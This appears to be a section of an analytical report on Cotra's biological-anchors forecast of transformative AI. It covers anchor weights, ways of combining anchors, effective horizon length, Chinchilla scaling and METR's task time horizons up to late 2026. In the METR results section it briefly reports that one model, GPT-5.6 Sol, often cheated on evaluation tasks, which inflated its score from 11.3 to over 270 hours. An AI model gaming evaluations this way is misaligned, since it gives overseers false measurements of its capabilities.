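The following table shows the effect of the weights alone, using Cotra's other inputs in the simplified model for every set. Each set lists the weights for lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon, long horizon and evolution, in that order. Any remaining weight goes to "none of these".

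| Choice of weights | Weights (%) | Chance by 2030 | Median year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 5, 20, 10, 30, 15, 10 | 9% | 2048 | 77% |
| All six equal | 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 14% | 2047 | 75% |
| Neural-network anchors only | 0, 33, 0, 33, 33, 0 | 7% | 2045 | 88% |
| Alexander | 20, 20, 0, 20, 20, 20 | 16% | 2045 | 81% |
| Hobbhahn, best guess | 10, 24, 1, 35, 17, 3 | 12% | 2045 | 80% |
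| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 16, 40, 1, 20, 10, 3 | 17% | 2041 | 83% |

The medians stay within seven years of each other, although the chance of transformative AI by 2030 more than doubles from the lowest row to the highest. Only Hobbhahn's aggressive version moves the median out of the medium-horizon anchor, because it gives the lifetime and short-horizon anchors a combined weight of 56%. Cotra's own aggressive settings gave those two anchors 50% instead of 25%, and the earliest median she considered plausible was 2040.

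By December 2023 Hobbhahn thought that even his aggressive forecast was too late, and his median for human-level AI was 2030 or earlier. No row of the table has a median close to that. Someone who keeps Cotra's other inputs has to put nearly half the weight or more on the lifetime anchor to get a median around 2030.

### Why Cotra chose these weights

Cotra started from equal weights, then adjusted them. She regarded the long-horizon anchor as a conservative default. Simply training a model directly on a long task might work, with each piece of data taking around a subjective year to produce. But she saw several ways researchers might manage with less, so she gave the medium horizon more weight.

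Cotra found it plausible that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would be transformative, and weight on the short-horizon anchor reflected that view. But she expected transformative tasks to need longer horizons than text prediction, and she did not think the GPT-3 results were clear evidence against this. One reader asked why she had assumed that the data requirement grows in direct proportion to the horizon. She replied that her uncertainty about this had led her to put more weight on both the short horizon and "none of these".

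Cotra had two versions of the genome anchor in mind. In one, researchers train a single model with unusually few parameters, and in the other, they train a compact model that then generates a much larger one. Neither resembled the systems people were building. *Biological Anchors* adds two objections from biology. The Japanese canopy plant has a genome about fifty times as large as a human's, and much of the human genome describes things such as the proteins in a kidney. Dropping the genome anchor has little effect on the overall median, though, because the anchor's own median is close to the middle of the mixture.

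Cotra's reasons matter most for the lifetime anchor. She used much the same evidence against it three times, to raise its median from 1e24 to 1e28 FLOP, to give it only 5% of the weight, and to remove probability from the low-compute end of every anchor, which affected this one most. Each step is reasonable alone, but by taking all three she may have counted the absence of TAI in 2020 more than once.

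The first of these steps also changed the shape of the forecast. In an early version, Cotra had assumed about one human lifetime of computation, and the mixture had two peaks. After she multiplied that assumption by about a thousand, the lower peak shrank to a modest bump. She told Filan that views on timelines had been artificially split between people who expected AI any day and people who thought it was perhaps 70 years away. She thought her report helped justify a single broad hump. The report does help justify one, but part of the forecast's smoothness comes from moving the lowest anchor towards the others.

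Kokotajlo objected that Cotra had used recent evidence in only one direction. He agreed that the boom in deep learning was smaller than he would expect if one more order of magnitude of computation were enough for TAI. But it was also much larger than he would expect if fifteen more were needed, so the anchors that require the most computation should lose weight too. This is a good objection. If we halve the weights on evolution and "none of these" and share the freed ten percentage points among the other anchors in proportion to their weights, the median moves about three years earlier.

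In another exchange, a reader asked Cotra which models with a massive economic impact she would expect to see before transformative ones became affordable. Someone else suggested self-driving cars, which were still unfinished even though companies had spent far more on them than it cost to train DeepMind's StarCraft program. The reply was that most of this money had probably not gone into training large networks. The respondent guessed that the networks in cars, call centres and robots had less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. If so, their limited success in 2020 was weak evidence about what a larger network could do, and therefore against the lifetime anchor.

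Filan wondered whether psychology could help, since the choice between the lifetime and evolution anchors resembles the old argument over how much of the mind is innate. Cotra had avoided that literature because she expected it to be a mess. She also pointed out that the lifetime anchor could be far too low even if the mind looks like a blank slate. People might learn nearly all their specific behaviour during life, but with a learning method so efficient that evolution took a very long time to find it.

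### Rival hypotheses or noisy measurements

A mixture is the right way to combine the anchors only if the weights mean what Cotra took them to mean. Her colleague David Roodman questioned that interpretation when he reviewed a draft in April 2020, five months before she released the report. He called her approach "ecumenical" because it gave weight to several frameworks that contradict one another. He found this pragmatic and humble, but thought it threw away information. He argued that all the frameworks in principle measure the same quantity, so their estimates should agree, and Cotra had not required them to.

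The standard Bayesian way to combine independent measurements of one quantity, with no prior preference among values, is to multiply their distributions and rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to one. If the distributions are bell curves, the result is also a bell curve. Its centre is the average of the original centres, weighted by precision (one divided by the variance), so more precise measurements count for more. The combined estimate is more precise than any single measurement.

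Suppose one anchor's estimate of the requirement is centered on 1e32 FLOP and another's on 1e37, like the short and long horizons, each with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. An equal mixture of the two and their product both have a median of 3e34 FLOP. But the mixture has two peaks, with about a 7% chance that the requirement is within a factor of ten of that median, while the product has one narrow peak at the median and an 84% chance. Roodman noted that this is odd, because the combined estimate can land in a "no-man's-land" that is unlikely under either source. The reasoning is that if both measurements are valid, a value between them is the least unlikely.

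If the second anchor has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, its precision falls to a quarter of the first anchor's. The product then centres on 1e33, and the median of the equal mixture is about 5e33.

Applying the product to all six anchors, keeping the standard deviation at three orders of magnitude, gives a median of 2e34 FLOP, close to the mixture's. But the standard deviation of the combined estimate shrinks to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The chance of TAI by 2030 falls to almost nothing, and the chance by 2100 rises above 99%. Two people who agree on every anchor and on the median could therefore still disagree sharply about the chance of TAI in the early years that Open Philanthropy cared about.

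Readers who discussed Roodman's review mostly sided with Cotra. They argued that the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors describe different routes to the first transformative model and that at most one can be right, so multiplying them would produce a confident forecast of a middle outcome that neither anchor predicts. They also noted that Cotra had not presented each anchor as a complete estimate. For example, she could have divided the evolution figure by some factor for how much better researchers are at searching than natural selection is, but she left it as a soft upper bound.

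The mixture seems the better choice. Even if one accepts Roodman's premise, the product would be too confident, because all six anchors depend on the same estimate of the brain's computing power. An error in that estimate would make all six wrong, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six independent measurements.

The readers' defence doesn't settle what the weights represent. More than one route could work, and the one that needs the least compute would normally come first, so an anchor's weight has to be the probability that its route needs the least compute of those that work. Suppose there are two routes and each has an independent 50% chance of working. The one that needs less compute should get a weight of 50%, the other 25%, and "none of these" the remaining 25%. A forecaster who used each route's chance of working as its weight would give them 50% each and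 leave nothing for the possibility that neither works. Somebody can therefore be nearly certain that a rerun of evolution would produce intelligence and still give the evolution anchor only 10%.

Users did not always keep to that meaning. Besides his best guess, Hobbhahn published an "independent impression" with a median of about 2041, in which he adjusted the anchor weights to allow for pandemics, wars, economic disruption and unknown problems. He warned that the individual weights in that version meant little and that readers should look only at the final curve.

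Roodman did not want Cotra to multiply the distributions mechanically either. He wanted her to ask what could reconcile such different answers, and he came to prefer a single framework with two levels of training. At the inner level, a single network trains, or a single animal learns as it matures. At the outer level, researchers or evolution try out different designs for the learner, and each trial takes a full run of the inner level. In this framework, a lifetime is one inner run, at about 1e24 FLOP, and evolution's 1e41 FLOP is equivalent to 1e17 such runs. Choosing between the two anchors then means estimating how many full training runs researchers need to find a design that works. One reader of Cotra's draft, using a similar analogy, guessed between 10 and 100, because developers of the largest models settle most design choices in smaller experiments and train the final model only once.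 The reader admitted that the guess was "not based on anything in particular", but people can compare it with how laboratories work.

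## What effective horizon length is and what it is worth in years

The short-horizon, medium-horizon and long-horizon anchors together have 65% of the weight in the 2020 forecast and differ in one input, the effective horizon length. Cotra called it "my biggest source of uncertainty" about these anchors and thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible.

### Waiting for feedback

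The effective horizon is how long it takes, in subjective seconds, to tell from the data whether a small change to the model helped. It is about a third of a second for predicting the next word and 600 seconds for a StarCraft program that learns only from who won. Cotra gave Filan the example of someone who works on a college maths problem for an hour before looking up the answer, which makes the horizon an hour. If a founder judged every decision only by whether the company was still in business three years later, the horizon would be about 1e8 seconds.

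The length of a task is only a rough guide to its horizon. A customer service call lasts a few minutes, but to handle one, a model mostly has to learn to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that at every word. Company founders also learn a lot from customers and employees within days.

Cotra distinguished long horizons from noisy feedback. Suppose an image classifier is told whether its guess was right for only one image in a hundred. It needs many more images, but it can process them all at once, because no guess depends on an earlier one. Making a pot of coffee, by contrast, takes several steps in order, and the result is clear only at the end. She was willing to assume that future tasks would be about as noisy as existing ones, but horizons had been getting longer. In 2015, programs that played Atari games took account of rewards about seven seconds ahead. By 2020, programs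 that played the strategy games StarCraft and Dota 2 took account of rewards minutes ahead.

### The formula

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra calculated the compute requirement as

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

where *F* is the model's FLOP per subjective second and *H* is the effective horizon length. The last term, *KP*^α, is the number of data points, each of them one horizon long. *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* and α come from measurements of how much data existing networks need. Cotra's central value for α was 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs 6.3 times as many data points.

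She set *F* at 1e16 and derived *P* from it. Existing networks performed 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they processed an input. She estimated from speech, reading and human reaction times that a model would need to process an input between once every ten seconds and ten times a second. From these ranges she chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

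One reader of her later work put the report's median at 22 trillion data points, or about 2e13. The table uses this number and the midpoint of each range of horizons. It also includes a larger estimate, scaled up from GPT-3, which had 1.75e11 parameters and trained on 3e11 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 3e14 parameters is about 1,700 times as large. Raising 1,700 to the power 0.8 gives about 390, so the larger model needs about 390 times as many data points, or 1.2e14.

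| Anchor | Horizon (subjective seconds) | FLOP with 2e13 data points | FLOP with 1.2e14 data points | Cotra's stated median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 | 6e30 | 4e31 | 1e31 |
| Medium | 3e4 (about 9 hours) | 6e33 | 4e34 | 3e34 |
| Long | 3e7 (about a year) | 6e36 | 4e37 | 1e38 |

Cotra's successive medians are about 3,000 times apart, although the horizons are only 1,000 times apart and nothing else in the formula changes. Rounding probably explains the difference. If the exact medians were near 3e31, 3e34 and 3e37, the lowest and highest would each be about halfway between two powers of ten on a logarithmic scale. Cotra would then have rounded them to 1e31 and 1e38, while Epoch AI would have rounded them to 1e32 and 1e37, the figures used elsewhere in this report.

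That leaves a gap of about a factor of five between 2e13 data points and the medium-horizon median, and the larger number of data points closes it. In a worked example, Cotra set *K* to 1,700, which would give 6.5e14 data points and overshoot the median by a factor of seven. Her forecast used wide distributions for *K* and α, so no single pair of values has to reproduce it exactly. The values for the number of data points span a factor of about 30.

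The horizon can change the result by much more, because it multiplies everything else and no measurement constrained it. With 1.2e14 data points, training requires about 1e30 FLOP if the horizon is one subjective second and about 1e39 if it is a billion seconds. Under Cotra's trends in prices, algorithms and budgets, the lower amount becomes affordable in the early 2030s and the higher one around 2070. At the growth rates of the early 2020s, the same increase of nine orders of magnitude would take less than nine years.

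The formula also helps explain why Cotra considered the brain's computing power even more important. If *F* is ten times larger, so is *P*, and the model needs 6.3 times as much data, which raises the requirement 63-fold. Carlsmith's range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, so the requirement spans about seven. But Carlsmith had written a long report on the brain's computing power, while Cotra told Filan that the effect of horizon length "hasn't been directly studied at all."

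### Learning to learn

Cotra's argument for long horizons started from how slowly networks learn. Professional StarCraft and Dota players train for a few years, while DeepMind's StarCraft program trained on 400,000 subjective years of play and OpenAI's Dota program on 7,000. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read, yet in 2020 GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involved language.

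Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new things about as efficiently as people do. It could make the economy of 2020 grow ten times faster by taking over a wide range of jobs, which would require picking up new skills at work, or by speeding up research, which would require mastering ideas that its training data did not contain. She doubted that researchers would write a learning algorithm by hand that matched a person, because they had used gradient descent for decades without making it much more efficient. She expected them to use meta-learning, in which gradient descent trains a model that has its own, faster way of learning.

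In meta-learning, a data point is a whole attempt to learn something. To find out which of two similar models learns better, researchers have to let both study a new skill and compare the results. In evolution, such comparisons happened about once per generation, which took months or years. Cotra therefore took months or years as the "naive" default for the horizon.

She tried the formula on a smaller problem, training a model to master an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 FLOP per subjective second. The result was 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million in 2020. (Her printed formula has 1e11 in place of the parameter count, but the answer matches 3e9.) Nobody had much reason to spend that on a model that plays video games, so the limited success of meta-learning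 was compatible with her argument but did not support it.

A critic of the horizon hypothesis pointed out that researchers can choose whether to use meta-learning. If it requires long horizons and costs more than ordinary training, they will avoid it, so having the option can only speed up progress. This is a good objection if ordinary training can also produce TAI, which Cotra doubted in 2020.

### From years to hours

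Cotra described several ways researchers might train a model on a long task without waiting for the outcome each time, so she did not simply adopt the default. Human overseers could reward a model for actions that pay off much later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth, although the benefit comes years later. Researchers could also train a model on short steps of reasoning and combine many steps into a long argument. Some skills might carry over from short problems to long ones, as the rules of addition do.

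Long-term behaviour might also be simple enough to learn from a few examples. For instance, a program might have to control a complicated body and also decide whether to walk left or right. Feedback on the choice of direction comes only after 10,000 steps, but nearly all of what the program has to learn is how to walk, and feedback on that comes quickly. Cotra suspected something similar had happened in Dota 2. A game takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program played very well with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at fast combat that it could win with mediocre strategy.

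She thought methods like these could plausibly shorten the horizon of meta-learning by two or three orders of magnitude, from months to hours or days. She thought they were less likely to shorten it by five or six, to seconds or minutes, so her median was several subjective hours. She also expected the methods to work better by 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, and said a more accurate model would shift probability towards shorter horizons over time.

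Most training would probably mix short and long horizons, and the average horizon can depend on very rare data. Cotra tried a rule in which a fraction *q* of the data points has a horizon of one second, the same fraction of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 4.4 subjective years if *q* is 20% and 15 minutes if *q* is 80%. Even at 80%, more than half of the average comes from data points with the longest horizon, although only about one in two million data points has that horizon.

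People who expected a model to learn nearly everything from predicting the next word would put the average horizon length at around a second. If 1% of the data has to consist of year-long attempts to learn something, the average is at least 3e5 seconds, or nearly four days. Cotra leaned towards the longer estimate when she began her investigation but was very unsure by the end. She thought different intuitions about the mix of short and long horizons explained much of the disagreement over timelines among the people she talked to.

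The genome anchor can serve as a guess about the same mixture. In this version, researchers train an ordinary large network, and the genome's size indicates how much of its training data must have a long horizon. Cotra found this more convincing than the idea that researchers would soon design a network as compact as a genome. But this version also implied that somebody could have trained the video game learner for two or three million dollars, which nobody had done.

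### Measuring the multiplier

Cotra described to Filan a hypothetical puzzle game that takes a good player an hour per level and gives no score until the level is solved. If researchers could train a model to play it with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implied, she said, she would put a lot more weight on short horizons.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) studied the question more directly in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by acting and receiving rewards. The OpenAI researchers trained models of many sizes on three simple video games, a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and a task of labelling handwritten digits.

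Game scores don't rise smoothly with computation. In StarPilot, a shooting game, reaching 5 or 10 points takes some skill in aiming and dodging, but reaching 15 or 20 takes little more skill. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured each model's performance as the least computation that a model of any size in the same family needed to reach the same score. By this measure, performance followed a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of play, much as it does in language models.

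In experiments by Hilton and colleagues, the best model size grew as the training computation raised to a power between about 0.4 and 0.8. If computation is proportional to parameters times data, the amount of data grows as the number of parameters raised to a power between 1.5 and 0.25. Cotra's exponent of 0.8 is well inside that range, but the range is so wide that, when extrapolated from GPT-3's size to 3e14 parameters, its two ends give amounts of data that differ by four orders of magnitude. Hilton and colleagues warned against taking their exponents literally, because they had not tuned every training run separately and had trained some of the larger models for too short a time.

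The multiplier also varied widely between tasks. A model of a given size needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digits. The researchers suspected that horizon length was part of the reason, and used the digits to test its effect separately.

The model saw a random digit at each step and received an immediate reward for labeling it correctly. The researchers created an artificial horizon without changing the length of the task by making the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier choices as well as the one that earned it. They varied how far back the credit went, from 1 step to 256, and counted how many digits a model had to see before it reached 99% accuracy.

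The number of digits needed fitted the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon. The fixed part reflects the difficulty of the task, and the proportional part comes from crediting choices that had nothing to do with the reward. If the fixed part is 100 units and each step of horizon adds one, lengthening the horizon from 1 step to 10 raises the data requirement by only 9%, but lengthening it from 1,000 steps to 10,000 multiplies it by about nine. The fit was worse for short horizons and large models. At the shortest horizons, the requirement fell slightly as the horizon grew, which the researchers attributed to imperfect training settings.

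Because Cotra defined effective horizon length so that the data requirement is proportional to it, the result can't refute that proportionality. It does show that a forecaster can't infer the effective horizon just from the delay before a reward. If the fixed part is large, a task with a thousand times the delay may need far less than a thousand times the data. Hilton and colleagues did not know whether the fixed part is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

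A reader of *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum post about the study, asked whether the result should raise or lower Cotra's long-horizon estimates. The reply was that this depended on the reader's earlier expectations, and that someone who had assumed the training requirement was simply proportional to horizon length should now expect a lower one. But the experiment rewarded every correct digit, and rarer rewards could raise the requirement again. The digits also came in random order, so the model never had to explore or plan ahead the way a founder would.

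Other experiments do little to settle this. According to a comment under *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, studies of scaling in reinforcement learning usually vary the amount of training on a game of fixed length. When they include longer games, the games are often longer because the opponent is stronger, which also makes them harder in other ways.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, a later study of programs that learn from recorded behaviour, suggests that the horizon may do more than multiply the amount of training needed. Many existing methods stopped improving well short of the best possible performance, even with up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data, and the study identified the horizon as the main cause. If more data doesn't help, a formula that multiplies the data by the horizon underestimates what those methods require. But the formula overestimates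 the requirement for the methods researchers will actually use if they can redesign the training to shorten the horizon.

*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a review by a researcher at Epoch AI, tentatively concluded that the hypothesis was of no practical use for estimating the requirement for TAI. Horizon length is hard to measure, and techniques such as curriculum learning, which starts a model on easier problems, save an unknown amount of computation.

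A commenter in a related discussion explained why effective horizon length is hard to measure. Researchers could train many models on the task and fit a curve, but few organisations can do this well, and only for existing training methods. Researchers could instead reason about how quickly feedback arrives, but this probably gives too high an estimate, because nobody knows how to divide a long task such as running a company into shorter parts. The commenter still thought Cotra's broad range was reasonable but favoured its lower end, because researchers had repeatedly found ways to turn long problems into short ones.

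### The 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median for TAI to about 2040, raised her probability of TAI by 2036 to 35%, and put the probability by 2050 at 60%. Her most important reasons were about what a transformative model would have to do, and they made short horizons more plausible.

In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some starting point to an AI scientist, they would need only one year with AI developers that made the field progress ten times faster. Automating one field should take a smaller model than automating all of them, so this change lowered her estimates of both model size and horizon length.

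It also removed much of her reason for expecting meta-learning. A model that writes code and runs experiments on other models could speed up AI research without learning unfamiliar skills efficiently. Training data was plentiful, since programmers had published huge amounts of code, companies had more of their own, and employers could record what their engineers typed. Code also shows most of the reasoning behind a program, while a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation behind its results.

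Cotra had not concluded that meta-learning required less compute than she had thought. GPT-3 could pick up a pattern from a few examples, such as English sentences with French translations, but a bilingual person would see the pattern immediately, so this was still a short-horizon task. When some people cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from a couple of hours of play, she replied that a person needs less than a minute to see how such a game works. A reader called that comparison unfair, because the person has spent years watching objects move and collide. A model that trained on many video games and then learned a new one in a few hours would have impressed Cotra.

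She therefore added an anchor for "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its effective horizon was about one subjective second, compared with 32 seconds for the middle of the short-horizon anchor. Developers might still train the model further with human feedback or rewards, but she assumed this would need far less data than the original training.

On the figures above, GPT-N would take about 1e30 FLOP to train, 4.5 orders of magnitude less than the medium-horizon anchor. With Cotra's 2020 trends, using this lower requirement alone moves the date from 2044 to about 2033. Also applying her nearly tenfold correction to computation per dollar moves it to about 2030. Her new median was ten years later, so she evidently still gave considerable weight to larger requirements.

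Several smaller changes also moved her forecast earlier. Her model had extended the trends in hardware and algorithms as simple curves, but profitable AI products would attract more investment in research, and early AI systems might do some of that research themselves. Deep learning had also kept improving with scale for two more years, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected. However, she was surprised that companies had not done more with language models, such as building assistants that could write emails or do simple shopping, or coding tools that programmers preferred to their existing ones.

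One commenter doubted that automating researchers would speed up AI tenfold. On two of the benchmarks that had surprised forecasters, the best results came from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of computation, and more researchers would not have made the computers any faster. This is a serious problem for the tenfold estimate, which assumes that a shortage of labour holds the field back.

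Others questioned the shape of the new forecast. It gave TAI almost a 4% chance of arriving in each year from 2036 to 2040, but only 1% in each year of the 2040s. Cotra replied that spending on training was growing quickly from a low level and could not keep up that pace forever. If tens of billions of dollars had not produced TAI by the 2040s, she argued, further increases would be harder to pay for. One of them agreed that growth would slow at some point, but saw no reason to be so sure it would happen around 2040.

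### Chinchilla

The 2022 revision also had to account for a new result about training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers had been making language models too large and training them on too little text. To get the best model from a fixed amount of computation, developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, with 20 or more tokens for each parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on fewer than two. People call the result Chinchilla, after the model the team trained to demonstrate it.

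Cotra's exponent of 0.8 came largely from an earlier study of language models, and Chinchilla replaced it with 1. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 3e14 parameters needs 6e15 data points, about 50 times as many as scaling up from GPT-3 with her exponent. If her other 2020 inputs stay the same, the medium-horizon date moves from 2044 to about 2057. The effect on her actual forecast would have been smaller because, as nostalgebraist recalled, she had already given substantial probability to exponents of 1 or more.

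Cotra took Chinchilla as a reason to expect a higher data requirement. One reader was puzzled that discovering a better way to train models could delay TAI, since developers could still use the old way. The delay arises because the model fixes the number of parameters in advance, based on the brain. A forecaster who fixed the level of performance instead would find that developers could reach it with less computation, and sooner. nostalgebraist thought Chinchilla should shorten people's actual timelines, unless developers ran out of data, even though it lengthened the timeline in the model, which is "always waiting for its 'sufficiently expensive model'".

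Running out of data was a real possibility. By one estimate, about 3.2 trillion tokens of public text were available for training, and 6e15 is nearly 2,000 times that. Developers could use video, audio and other data, or train less efficiently, with more computation and less text.

Another reader argued that Chinchilla undermined the choice of a brain-sized model. An animal can double its experience only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, both difficult. Larger brains may therefore have evolved to make up for a shortage of data. Developers can collect more data much more easily, so a smaller model might match a person. The main reply was that larger networks learn faster from the same data, and that learning quickly is much of what people mean by intelligence. But this advantage matters less if, as Cotra had come to believe, the first transformative model doesn't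 need to learn as efficiently as a person.

The puzzled reader had the stronger argument about dates. Chinchilla lets developers reach a given performance with less computation, which Cotra's model counts as algorithmic progress. A forecaster who raises the data requirement because of Chinchilla should also count that saving, or the forecast will include the extra data the better method needs but leave out the computation it saves.

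## What trained AI systems show about horizons and anchors

When Cotra estimated horizon lengths in 2020, her best evidence came from game-playing programs and a language model that was of little use in most jobs. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. These models' abilities are evidence about how long training horizons need to be, and the size of the largest training runs is evidence about the anchors. But the best-known measurements of these abilities use the word "horizon" for a different quantity, and people have confused the two quantities.

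### Length of task and speed of feedback

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% task time horizon, which is the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure. It describes how well a finished model performs, whereas effective horizon length describes how long feedback takes to arrive in training.

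A model's training horizon can be very different from the length of the tasks it can complete. Predicting the next word gives feedback after about a third of a subjective second, but a model trained mostly this way may still finish a task that takes a programmer eight hours, much as someone who learned arithmetic from short exercises can do a company's accounts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. A model then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes people a time *t*, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

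*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, for example, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. The people METR timed knew little about each project beforehand, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a new contractor's day than to an experienced employee's.

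### Results up to November 2026

| Model | METR result published | 50% task time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, or more than 270 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

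The last result comes from a new, harder set of tasks that METR introduced in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

METR needed new tasks because models had nearly exhausted the old ones. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 old tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol has two values because it often cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success. METR (2026) also found that fixing one modelling mistake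 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

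However, the same proportional increase in task length can add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for them than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

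### Does this rule out short training horizons?

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the "seconds" anchor. Models could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were progressing through tasks that take hours, but transformative AI had not arrived. He concludes that it must need a longer horizon.

Under Cotra's short-horizon anchor, developers could train a brain-sized model to be transformative with feedback that arrives within 1,000 subjective seconds. She put no limit on how long a task the finished model could do. The argument would work if the anchor instead meant that a model becomes transformative once it can do tasks lasting a few seconds. A model would count against her anchor only if it were trained with short horizons and about as much computation as the anchor requires, and were still not transformative. The anchor's median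 is 1e32 FLOP, around 200 times the effective compute of the largest runs of 2026 on the estimate below.

Alexander also mentions a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that models will need a task horizon of a few weeks to a few months before they seriously speed up their own development. He infers that the seconds, hours and years anchors were all wrong by at least a factor of ten. His inference has the same flaw, because a model trained with a horizon of seconds, hours or years might reach a task horizon of months.

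Cotra's effective horizon and the task horizon are easy to confuse because of a coincidence in growth rates. In Cotra's formula, a tenfold longer effective horizon takes ten times as much computation. A task horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year, and effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year. But ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, puts the earlier doubling time at around 210 days, which is only 3.3-fold a year. If effective compute grew at its average rate then too, a tenfold increase in it came with a task horizon only about three times as long, so task horizon does not grow in fixed proportion to effective compute.

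If anything, the results favour short training horizons. Developers reached week-long tasks with models that got a large part of their training from predicting the next word. A 40-hour work week is 144,000 seconds, well inside the medium-horizon range, so these tasks would have needed a medium-horizon training run if models had to train on feedback as slow as the tasks they will do.

### The share of reinforcement learning

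They got there through reinforcement learning as well as next-word prediction. The reinforcement learning tasks have been getting longer and taking more of the computation. In a forum thread started by tdko, a commenter cites a statement by xAI that it had spent similar amounts of computation on reinforcement learning and on pretraining (the next-word prediction stage) for its 2025 model Grok, which puts reinforcement learning's share at about half. Comparable figures for the leading models of 2026 are hard to find.

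Spending half of the computation on long tasks hardly changes the average horizon. Suppose half goes to predicting words and half to tasks on which feedback takes a subjective hour. One such task uses as much data as 10,800 word predictions, so the model makes 10,800 word predictions for every task it attempts. The average horizon over these data points is about two-thirds of a second, only twice that of pure word prediction.

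More generally, if reinforcement learning on long tasks takes a share *s* of the computation, the average horizon in subjective seconds is about

*H* ≈ (1/3) / (1 − *s*)

| Share of reinforcement learning | Average horizon (subjective seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 99% | 33 (middle of the short-horizon range) |
| 99.97% | about 1,000 (start of the medium-horizon range) |

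By this measure, the models of 2026 would count as short-horizon even if 90% of their training had been reinforcement learning. The calculation also overestimates the horizon length, because it assumes a model learns nothing from a task until the task ends.

The average may still understate the importance of long tasks. They may teach abilities that no amount of word prediction would, and a transformative model may need far more of them than developers have used so far. If so, long tasks' share of training would keep rising, and the horizon would rise too. The fall in the doubling time gives this idea some support. It dropped from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 in 2025, and then to around 110, while developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. But as ryan_greenblatt noted in August 2025, neither that expansion nor several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had produced a very large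 jump.

### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that models attempted without external tools, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering), by March 2026 the 50% time horizon on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The essay's author had expected it to be four times as long. In two trials, models did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work on large software projects. On a difficult AI research task that was also easy to check, they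 made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mainly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing among them.

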